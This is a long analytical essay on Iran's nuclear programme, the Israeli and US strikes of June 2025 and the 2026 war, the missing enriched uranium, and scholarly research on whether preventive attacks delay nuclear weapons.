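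Iran denied wanting a bomb. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called nuclear weapons "unacceptable" in May 2025, according to AFP's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Grossi later said that the IAEA had never had information of a "structured systematic" Iranian programme to build a nuclear weapon. He presumably meant in recent years, because his statement is hard to reconcile with the agency's own findings about the years before 2003. His inspectors also had limited access. In November 2024 the agency's board expressed "profound concern" about Iran's lack of cooperation with them, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

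Some independent analysts were closer to the Israeli view. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (2025) scored the danger at 157 out of 180 that April, and its analysts warned that Iran might launch a secret crash programme at any moment. The score adds points for hostile rhetoric to points for short breakout time. A combined score like this can make a country look more likely to build a bomb when only its ability to build one has grown.

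The American agencies' judgment that Iran was not building a bomb is consistent with Israel's judgment that Iran could soon build one. To justify attacking in June 2025, Israel also had to believe that it might not get enough warning later, or that it would lose the chance to act.

A few hundred kilograms of uranium is easy to move and a weapons laboratory is easy to hide, so if Khamenei had secretly ordered a bomb, Israel might have had only weeks to find out and respond. But Israeli intelligence had penetrated the Iranian programme deeply, which gave Israel more reason to wait for an actual order.

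The closing window for an attack was therefore probably the more important part of Israel's case. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, March 2025) reported that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness as a unique opportunity. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were supposed to deter an attack on Iran, and had knocked out much of Iran's air defence in October 2024. But Iran might repair its defences, and Israeli leaders feared that it was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. This is the "better now than later" logic of preventive war. Iran's leaders had given no order to build a bomb, and most of the urgency came from how vulnerable Iran was at the time.

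### Why being close to a bomb did not protect Iran

Iranian leaders had hoped that their nuclear capability would discourage an attack. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the researchers who found that latency offers some protection, expects this to work only if a state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake, and does not have a programme unambiguously intended for weapons. Such a state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or to use a future bomb in revenge. It can also leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one.

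In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, tests these ideas against events from 2023 to 2025. He argues that Iran met all three conditions and that its strategy still failed.

At first, Iran's nuclear programme seemed to work as a deterrent. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, militias backed by Iran attacked American forces more than 170 times in about four months. The United States responded cautiously at first, and it twice persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

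In April 2024 Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel to retaliate, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on those sites could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then destroyed air-defence equipment guarding one of the sites but did not hit the site itself. Iranian officials may well have concluded that the warning had deterred Israel from attacking it.

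Brewer thinks American pressure better explains why Israel held back. The Biden administration urged Israel not to hit nuclear sites in April 2024 and again that October, when Israel struck Iran much harder but still spared its enrichment plants. Israel attacked the plants only in June 2025, when a new American president did not urge the same restraint. By then Iran had mostly stopped making nuclear threats. It made very few in October 2024, even though it had more reason to fear an attack than in April, which suggests that its leaders had come to see such threats as dangerous. They pursued diplomacy instead, while their scientists quietly worked on the missing steps toward a bomb.

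Brewer argues that Iran was conventionally weak, and that its nuclear programme was advanced enough to frighten its enemies while still so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack it. Israel probably doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and was confident that it could detect a rush to build a bomb and strike before Iran finished.

Even if Iran's enemies believed it would build a bomb if attacked, that threat would deter them only if they also believed it would not build one if left alone. Tristan Volpe, another scholar of latency, argues that this promise gets harder to believe as a state gets closer to a bomb. Iran made this commitment problem worse by enriching more uranium and doing secret weapons research.

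Whether the case counts against Fuhrmann depends on how one reads his condition about ambiguous intentions. Brewer treats Iran as ambiguous because Khamenei had given no order, though he admits that the distinction may have meant little to decision-makers by 2025. A defender of Fuhrmann could say that the weapons research had left Israel in no doubt about Iran's intentions, so his theory correctly predicted failure. But if the condition depends on the attacker's perception, it is hard to test, because after any attack one can say that the attacker no longer saw any ambiguity. Brewer's account of what Iranian leaders thought is also partly guesswork, because he had no Iranian records and relied on the leaders' public statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials.

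Iran kept expanding its programme until Israel attacked in June 2025. On 12 June it told the IAEA that it intended to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine the site the next day, but cancelled when the attack began.

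## The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined early on 22 June. By the ceasefire of 24 June, they had wrecked most of the plants where Iran enriched uranium. The uranium probably survived, and no inspector has seen the most dangerous part of it since. Eight months later, the two countries attacked Iran again with much wider aims, and that war was still going on in early December 2026.

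### What the bombs could reach

Israel needed only one raid each to destroy the reactors at Osirak and Al Kibar, which were single buildings. Iran's programme was spread over many sites, so Israel planned a longer campaign. In the first hours Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders and some of its best-known nuclear scientists, and over the following days it bombed air defences, missile launchers and nuclear sites. An Israeli ambassador said the campaign had killed at least 14 scientists. Israel was trying to destroy expertise as well as buildings, since engineers who know how to make centrifuges can replace the ones destroyed. It is hard to tell how much these deaths slowed the programme, because Iran had been training nuclear specialists for decades.

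Centrifuges are much easier to break than the halls that hold them. The rotors spin so fast that a sudden loss of power or a strong shock can ruin them. Israel bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and also destroyed the power supply.

Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow's halls, which lie an estimated 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain. Only the United States has the GBU-57, a bomb of more than 13 tonnes that burrows into the ground before it explodes, and the B-2 bombers that carry it. The bomb's published penetration depth is about 60 metres, so the Americans aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts, which the Iranians had tried to cover with concrete a few days earlier. According to General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, the first bomb at each shaft was meant to remove the concrete cap and the next ones to go down the shaft. The B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs, 12 on Fordow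 and 2 on Natanz.

At Isfahan, the Americans used cruise missiles instead. Iran stored much of its highly enriched uranium there in a tunnel complex, and Caine reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the bunker-buster bombs to work. The attackers could hit the surface buildings and block the tunnel entrances, which might keep Iran from reaching the uranium for a while, but they apparently could not destroy it from the air.

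The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, so it had to judge the damage from commercial satellite pictures. It reported these results in September 2025:

| Site | What Iran did there | Damage in June 2025 | Last inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | Enriched uranium to 5% | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls | 27 May 2025 |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Enriched uranium to 5% and 60% | Surface part destroyed, underground part extensively damaged | 11 June 2025 |
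| Fordow | Enriched uranium to 5%, 20% and 60% | Probably very significant | 10 June 2025 |
| Isfahan, conversion plant | Changed uranium into other chemical forms | Damaged, including the area for making uranium metal | 21 May 2025 |
| Workshops at Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan | Made centrifuge parts | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj, hits at the other two | February 2021 |
| Khondab | Was building a heavy-water reactor | Hit before it held any nuclear material | 14 May 2025 |

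Iran's government counted about 1,060 people killed in the twelve days of fighting, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The American raid is not known to have killed anyone. Iran responded to it by firing missiles at Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar, and the ceasefire followed within about a day.

### Why "months" and "years" could both be right

Trump claimed that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Two days after the American raid, the press obtained a preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by only a few months. Other officials soon estimated much longer delays. The dispute was partly political, but the estimates also measured different things.

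| Who | Finding | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, June 2025 | Sites damaged but not destroyed, a delay of a few months | How soon Iran could get some of the programme working again |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe, June 2025 | Key sites destroyed, years to rebuild them | How long it would take to replace what had stood there |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of about two years | The setback to the programme as a whole |
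| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | A delay of many years, lasting as long as Iran could not get at nuclear material | How long Iran would need to develop a weapon |
| IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, June 2025 | Enormous damage, but some centrifuges could be running within months | How soon Iran could enrich any uranium at all |

Much of the gap exists because the last step needs so few centrifuges. Iran had installed more than 20,000 of them, and replacing them all, along with their halls, power supplies and workshops, would take years. But about 350 machines, fewer than 2% of the total, could turn some of the 60% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about two weeks. If Iran could still get at its stockpile and assemble a few hundred centrifuges somewhere, it might be able to produce that material within months of deciding to, even with most of the old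 programme still in ruins.

Iran would also have to turn the material into a weapon. Ratcliffe told members of Congress that losing its only plant for making uranium metal would set Iran back years. Rebuilding the plant probably would take years, but a government that wanted metal for one or two bombs could make it in a much smaller laboratory, which it would have strong reason to hide.

None of these officials had evidence from inside the bombed halls, and the DIA's analysts, writing within days of the raid, had low confidence in their estimate. Later press reports on a fuller American assessment described only Fordow as mostly destroyed. A damage estimate also could not show whether Iran would respond with a much larger programme, as Iraq did after Osirak.

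Iran has so far shown no visible sign of a similar effort. Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Grossi said in October 2026 there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. This supports the longer estimates for the known plants. It is weaker evidence about secret ones, because the IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuges well before the bombing.

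### The uranium nobody can count

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Journalists and governments still quote the total, but the agency cannot say how much Iran has now, where it is, or what chemical form it is in. The same is true of 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20% and more than eight tonnes enriched to 5% or less.

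Inspectors track nuclear material by keeping an unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera images, which they call continuity of knowledge. Under IAEA guidelines, they should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes near-daily inspections in Iran before June 2025. The record now has a long gap, so even if inspectors returned and found some of the uranium, they would have to work out whether the rest was lost under rubble or hidden elsewhere.

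The 60% uranium is most likely in the tunnels at Isfahan. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that it was still near its location a year earlier (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). But Iran had time to move some of it. On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Iran later claimed to have emptied Fordow and Natanz before the American raid. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the agency's June report gave less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews, and didn't mention the other places it might be.

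No inspector has visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on the eve of the attack. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had come under military attack, but did not say where it was. Diplomats believe it is inside the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency told its members that November that it knew neither the exact location nor whether the plant contained nuclear material. If Iran had installed centrifuges there before the bombing, the uranium and the machines to finish enriching it could be in the same mountain. Both could also be buried, or the plant could be empty.

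Iran has allowed some inspections, but it has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to account for the material that was in them. Newsday reported that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit every undamaged site at least once, except a power plant still under construction. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September 2026.

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo on a procedure for new inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement. On 20 November the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

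Iran says normal inspections are impossible while other states are threatening to bomb the sites being inspected. Grossi replies that Iran's obligations under the NPT continue whatever the circumstances. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as legal cover for their attacks, and it can point to the timing. In June 2025, Israel attacked one day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the February 2026 attack came one day after another critical report. There is no good evidence that the reports caused the attacks, which both needed months of preparation. But Iran now knows from experience that an inspector's record of where uranium is kept would be valuable to anyone who wanted to bomb it.

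Iran's refusal to give inspectors access to its uranium is hard to interpret, because a government secretly building a bomb would keep them away, and so might one that only wanted to protect the uranium from another raid. Since June 2025, outsiders have had to guess at both Iran's capability and its intentions, whereas before then they could at least measure its capability.

### From the ceasefire to a second attack

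In September 2025 the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear agreement had lifted came back into force. The agreement allowed any party to restore them without facing a Security Council veto, and Britain, France and Germany used this power shortly before it expired. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

The sanctions weakened an already troubled economy. Iran's currency collapsed in December, which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the "grand culmination" of the US pressure campaign. Mass protests broke out, and the government killed thousands of people in putting them down. Meanwhile, the United States was assembling its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

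On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked for access. The trucks might have been taking uranium out or bringing soil in to block the entrances against another attack. Satellite pictures of trucks in Iraq had misled American analysts in 2002. At Isfahan an inspector could have settled the question in a day or two, but Iran refused access.

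American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Grossi attended to advise them on how to verify an agreement. The second round ended without a deal, although the mediator said there had been progress. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The Trump administration gave several reasons for the war. In his State of the Union address that month, Trump had said that Iran was restarting its nuclear programme and developing missiles that could hit the United States. The first claim conflicted with his insistence since June that the programme had been obliterated. American intelligence had estimated that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles. At different times the administration spoke of overthrowing the regime, answering the massacre of protesters and taking Iran's oil and gas. Netanyahu had been urging Trump to strike the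 Iranian leadership, and Israeli intelligence was reportedly decisive in Trump's decision.

Only some of these aims had anything to do with latent nuclear capability, and they have fared differently:

| Stated aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon | No known weapon, but the enriched uranium is still missing |
| End the missile threat to the United States | No Iranian missile that can reach it, as before the war |
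| Change the regime | Khamenei is dead and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him |
| Answer the killing of protesters | The Islamic Republic is still in power |
| Take Iran's oil and gas | The US Navy is blockading Iran's exports |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz, an aim added after Iran closed it | Iran calls the strait closed, Washington calls it open, and ships are still coming under attack |

Iran's known enrichment plants were out of action, which made the nuclear case for attacking weaker than in June 2025. The case was stronger in one way, because nobody could check the uranium any longer, but much of that uncertainty resulted from the first attack and Iran's response to it.

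### Which nuclear sites the war hit

The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei and several other senior officials. American intelligence had believed that Khamenei was the one withholding the order to build a bomb. His death may have removed an obstacle to building one, though he had also overseen the whole programme, and outsiders know little about what his son intends.

Compared with June 2025, the nuclear sites seem to have been a small part of the target list. The IAEA lists attacks at three of them in its June 2026 report, relying on satellite pictures and what Iran told it:

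- At Natanz, the attackers damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant in the first days of the war. Iran reported further attacks on 12 and 21 March, and the agency saw damage to other buildings that had no nuclear role.
- At Bushehr, Iran reported attacks on four dates between 4 March and 27 April. One damaged a structure about 350 metres from a working power reactor.
- At Khondab, an attack on 27 March severely damaged the plant that produced heavy water.

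Unlike Osirak and Al Kibar, the Bushehr reactor was already running, so a direct hit could have spread radioactive material across the Gulf coast.

There is no public evidence that American or Israeli forces seized or destroyed the uranium. In June 2026 Trump was still insisting that Iran hand it over, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. By then, negotiators had turned to a preliminary deal that would postpone nuclear issues.

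### Ceasefires that did not last

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and American allies around the Gulf, where drones also struck data centres. It blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain all came under fire and attacked Iran in return. Israel and Hezbollah resumed fighting, and Israel occupied southern Lebanon.

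A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, but heavy Israeli air strikes on Lebanon threatened it within hours. Iran closed the strait again. After talks in Islamabad failed on 12 and 13 April, the US Navy began its own blockade of Iranian ports. The United States declared an open-ended ceasefire on 21 April, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and was supposed to lead to a final peace.

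The ceasefire lasted three weeks and collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. The two sides had disagreed over navigation in the strait, among other things, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. Since the collapse there has been neither peace nor a return to the bombing of the first weeks. In early August Trump had just backed away from major strikes again, Brennan (2026) reported in *No negotiations ongoing with the US, Iranian official says*. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive, and in October they launched a wave of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island, a strike that a US official described to JNS as self-defence.

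On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with no exceptions. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement because the blockade was enough. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between the two sides in late November.

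In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran had got what it wanted from the United States. That month the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, much of which inspectors had been able to see eighteen months earlier.

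### What the war has cost

The war has killed thousands of soldiers and civilians. The deadliest attack on American troops was on 1 March, when an undetected Iranian drone killed six army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that Army investigators judged Iran's attacks in the war's opening hours to be the most intense sustained air assault on American forces since the Second World War.

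By November 2026 the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion, excluding interest and veterans' care. Without adjusting for inflation, that is close to what the White House budget director had predicted the entire Iraq war would cost.

The war has hurt other countries mainly by raising energy prices. The closure of the strait caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised inflation and borrowing costs around the world. In early December oil still cost over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News. Exports from the Gulf had partly recovered by then, but shipping analysts at Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and said attacks were at their highest level since May.

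Iran has also lost a great deal of income. US Central Command claimed in November that the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. Each government says the other will give way first.

Most of this harm came from a war with several aims, so attributing all of it to the attempt to stop an Iranian bomb would be unfair. But leaving it out would be just as misleading, because preventing a bomb was one of the main reasons Washington gave for the war, and a government weighing a limited strike has to consider what sort of war might follow.

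### Did the June strikes buy time or bring on a larger war?

Eisenstadt, who had weighed the case for an attack three months before the strikes, argues that they upended a dangerous status quo and bought time. If Fordow had kept making about 34 kg of 60% uranium a month, and Iran had been able to supply the feed, the plant would have made roughly another 290 kg by the end of February 2026 and 600 kg by early December. At 42 kg per weapon, those amounts would be enough for 7 and 14 more weapons respectively. As far as anyone can see, Iran has made none of this additional uranium.

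This is a real gain, but it matters less than the totals suggest. Iran already had enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and Israel's position would change most if Iran went from having no bombs to having one. For a first bomb, Iran needs only a tenth of the uranium it had when the bombing began. The strikes did more to delay that first bomb by damaging the metal plant and killing weapons scientists, but outsiders know much less about how long those losses will hold Iran back.

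Critics answer that the strikes left the uranium in Iran, ended the inspections that had kept track of it and led to a much larger war. The first two points are well supported, though Iran chose to keep the inspectors out after the bombing stopped. Iran had also been restricting them since 2021, so the strikes turned a partial loss of knowledge into an almost complete one.

The link to the larger war is plausible but less certain. The loss of inspections helped bring back the sanctions, which damaged the economy and so helped set off the protests, and the government then killed protesters. The missing uranium also gave Washington a nuclear argument for attacking again. But the Europeans might have restored the sanctions anyway, since their power to do so was about to expire and Iran was far beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. Trump and Netanyahu also had aims in 2026 that had little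 to do with Iran's nuclear program. Iran had just failed to defend its airspace, and that weakness may have influenced them as much as their concern about the uranium.

An attacker who gains time by striking has to use it. After June 2025 the obvious use was an agreement that put the uranium back under inspection, and the Geneva talks were at least about that. The United States attacked two days after the second round, which ended the talks, and by November it was saying it did not need an agreement.

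The threat of further strikes remains. In late November Trump said that if the United States resumed bombing, it would hit Pickaxe Mountain, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. Iran has been digging this tunnel complex near Natanz for several years, and many analysts think its halls are deeper than Fordow's.

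## Do such attacks delay the bomb? The record across cases

People have argued for more than forty years about whether the 1981 attack on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb, because nobody can test what would have happened without it. Political scientists have therefore collected the known attacks on nuclear programmes and looked for a pattern. They found some delay, though not much, and most of the evidence for it comes from two Israeli raids.

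### Sixteen attacks, two of them in peacetime

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had set back the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Raids during a war that was already under way were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

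In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary for general readers, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and Al Kibar. Anyone who thinks the Osirak raid drove Iraq towards a bomb therefore disputes half of the peacetime evidence.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes the attacks up to 2007. To reach 16, one has to count repeated raids on the same few places:

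| Year | Attacker and target | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies, Norwegian plant making heavy water for Germany | A commando raid failed in 1942; bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944 |
| 1980 | Iran, Osirak | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel, Osirak | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq, Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr | Damage of varying severity |
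| 1991 | United States, many Iraqi sites | Heavy damage to some sites, others missed or unknown |
| 1993 | United States, Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah | One enrichment method set back significantly |
| 1998 | United States and Britain, Iraq | Apparently only one nuclear-related site hit, which held machine tools |
| 2007 | Israel, Al Kibar | Reactor destroyed |

Some of these cases are poorly suited to learning about prevention. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy, so the raids are weak evidence of what a state can achieve when it sets out to stop a bomb. The United States fired missiles at Iraq in January 1993, almost two years after the Gulf War, to punish it for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann and Kreps evidently don't count that strike or the one in 1998 as peacetime attacks. Adding them would double the peacetime cases from two to four, and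 a finding that one coding decision can change that much deserves caution.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that a strike can cause delay beyond the physical damage by stigmatising a programme, so that foreign suppliers stay away, as France did after 1981. In 2012 they doubted that this would work on Iran, which no longer needed much foreign help, had many sites, perhaps including secret ones, and had engineers who could rebuild. The uranium and centrifuges unaccounted for since June 2025 bear out their worry about what an attacker cannot find. So far, Iran has not rebuilt the known sites as quickly as they expected.

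Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before the danger was imminent. But an attack that early has the weakest basis in international law.

Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts far more operations, 70 between 1940 and 2023, because it also includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Horschig (2024) reports in *Turning a Blind Eye* that assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes. The larger count doesn't make it any clearer whether attacks delay the bomb. It includes Russian hacking of American nuclear laboratories for a purpose nobody has established, and the rise may be exaggerated because older secret operations may never have come to light. Horschig reads the research on assassinations as showing that they may delay a programme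 but do not stop it.

### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined when states attack nuclear programs in the first place. They coded every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two governments' foreign policies differed widely.

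Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting very probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the calculation with the original data and code and got the same result. This rules out an arithmetic error, but not a mistake in deciding which cases count. The data stop in 2000, before Al Kibar, so they include only one strike that Fuhrmann and Kreps would call peacetime.

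In January 2012 the same researchers thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel attacked in June 2025, after the two countries had exchanged direct fire twice in 2024. The forecast looks poor, but on this rough test the link they drew between earlier direct fighting and attack held up fairly well.

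Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. That is hard to reconcile with the attacks that governments planned and then dropped, in which both worries came up repeatedly. Perhaps these fears matter after a government has drawn up a plan but before it gives the order, and too few cases reach that stage for a statistical test to detect the effect.

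### The attacks that never came

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann reports that the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that a communist dictatorship with a bomb would become more aggressive. The United States held back, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

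Less than eight years later, an American president visited Beijing. China has never used a nuclear weapon, and it has not fought the United States since the Korean War. An American who expects a war over Taiwan may still regret the decision, since China's arsenal would make that war far more dangerous. But the harm Kennedy feared did not occur in his generation or the next.

The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites during the two countries' 1969 border crisis. China already had the bomb, so an attack could have shrunk its arsenal but not prevented it from getting one. The two governments opened border talks that October, and the crisis passed without a major war.

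India came closer to attacking. Indira Gandhi explored a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did the same in 1986 and 1987. Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us," in the words of an account that Fuhrmann quotes. Pakistan was meanwhile considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites, and Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta might well have started a war.

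Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It fought India in the mountains around Kargil the next year and again for a few days in 2025, and both conflicts stayed limited. The worst consequence of India's decision not to attack Kahuta may have been the spread of centrifuge technology to Iran. A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network that supplied the technology, which helped Iran build the programme that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

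In 1994 the United States prepared for a possible attack on North Korea, after inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and the North announced it would leave the NPT. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The two governments instead reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

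The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium program for about eight years, which compares well with the disputed delay from the Osirak raid, and it killed no one. It is still usually called a failure because North Korea eventually got the bomb. North Korea also secretly sought enrichment technology during the freeze, much as Iraq did after the raid.

In two less familiar cases, states considered attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African enrichment plant and got no encouragement. South Africa went on to build a handful of bombs but dismantled them around the end of the Cold War, which shows that a country that gets the bomb may not keep it.

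### A comparison that flatters the bombers

Attackers have bombed the nuclear programmes of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which had nuclear weapons at the time. None of the four is known to have built a bomb since. On Fuhrmann's list, foreign governments seriously considered bombing the programmes of six other countries before they had an arsenal, but did not do it. Those six countries, China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan, India and North Korea, all went on to build nuclear weapons.

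If the raids had been assigned at random among those ten countries, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance of so clean a split. But governments considered the chance of success when choosing targets. Fuhrmann points out that attackers consider whether they have the necessary forces, how many sites they must destroy and how the target might retaliate. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential building. China was enormous, and North Korea could shell Seoul. Countries that are hard to attack often have the size, skills or powerful allies that also help in building a bomb, so the two groups would probably have fared differently even without the attacks.

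The four attacked countries also suffered much besides the raids. The Allies defeated Germany in 1945, inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after a war over Kuwait, and Syria fell into civil war. Iran's case is still unresolved. Among the spared countries, India had exploded a nuclear device ten years before Pakistan considered an attack, and Israel probably had its first bombs by the time of the 1967 war, so a raid might have come too late to stop either country.

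States also attack the governments they fear most. Those governments may be the most determined to rebuild, which would bias the record the other way, making raids look less effective than they would be against an average programme. The preference for easy targets probably biases the record more, because leaders who dropped their plans so often cited the drawbacks. An attacker facing a large, dispersed programme should therefore expect to achieve less than Israel did at Al Kibar.

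The biggest flaw in the comparison is that it leaves out all the programmes that nobody tried to bomb or seriously planned to.

### How often latency leads to a bomb

Fuhrmann and Tkach built a dataset of the 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants whose construction began between 1939 and 2012. They counted a country as latent if it had at least one plant, even a laboratory-scale one. By that definition, 31 countries became able to make bomb material, and 10 of them (32%) built nuclear weapons.

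Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 latent countries and divide them by what they did:

| What the country did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a weapons programme | 5 | 16% |
| Had a weapons programme at some point but never got a bomb | 17 | 53% |
| Got a bomb | 10 | 31% |

At most four of those 17 were bombed, so at least 13 governments stopped short of a weapon without an air raid. The fact that all six spared countries built the bomb therefore looks more like a sign that other governments plan attacks on the programmes already most likely to succeed than proof that only bombing works.

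About 31% is a reasonable starting estimate of how often latency has led to a bomb, but the chance that a state will build one if left alone is presumably higher. Some of the 22 states that did not build a bomb, including Taiwan, gave up under heavy pressure, and at least two, Iraq and Iran, came under attack.

Other adjustments lower the rate. The first five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) all tested bombs by 1964, before the NPT existed, and mostly built their plants for that purpose. Without them, 5 of the remaining 27 latent countries got a bomb, or about 19%. The 17 are also a mixed group. Whitlark and Mehta do not list Japan among the five countries that never had a weapons programme, so it falls among the 17, presumably because of its research during the Second World War.

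Secrecy is a stronger warning sign than latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of their 31 countries had begun at least one plant in secret, and that all 21 arguably had a weapons programme at some stage. A government that discovers a hidden enrichment plant therefore has good reason to suspect a weapons programme. But only 10 countries have ever built a bomb, so at least 11 of the 21, more than half, did not.

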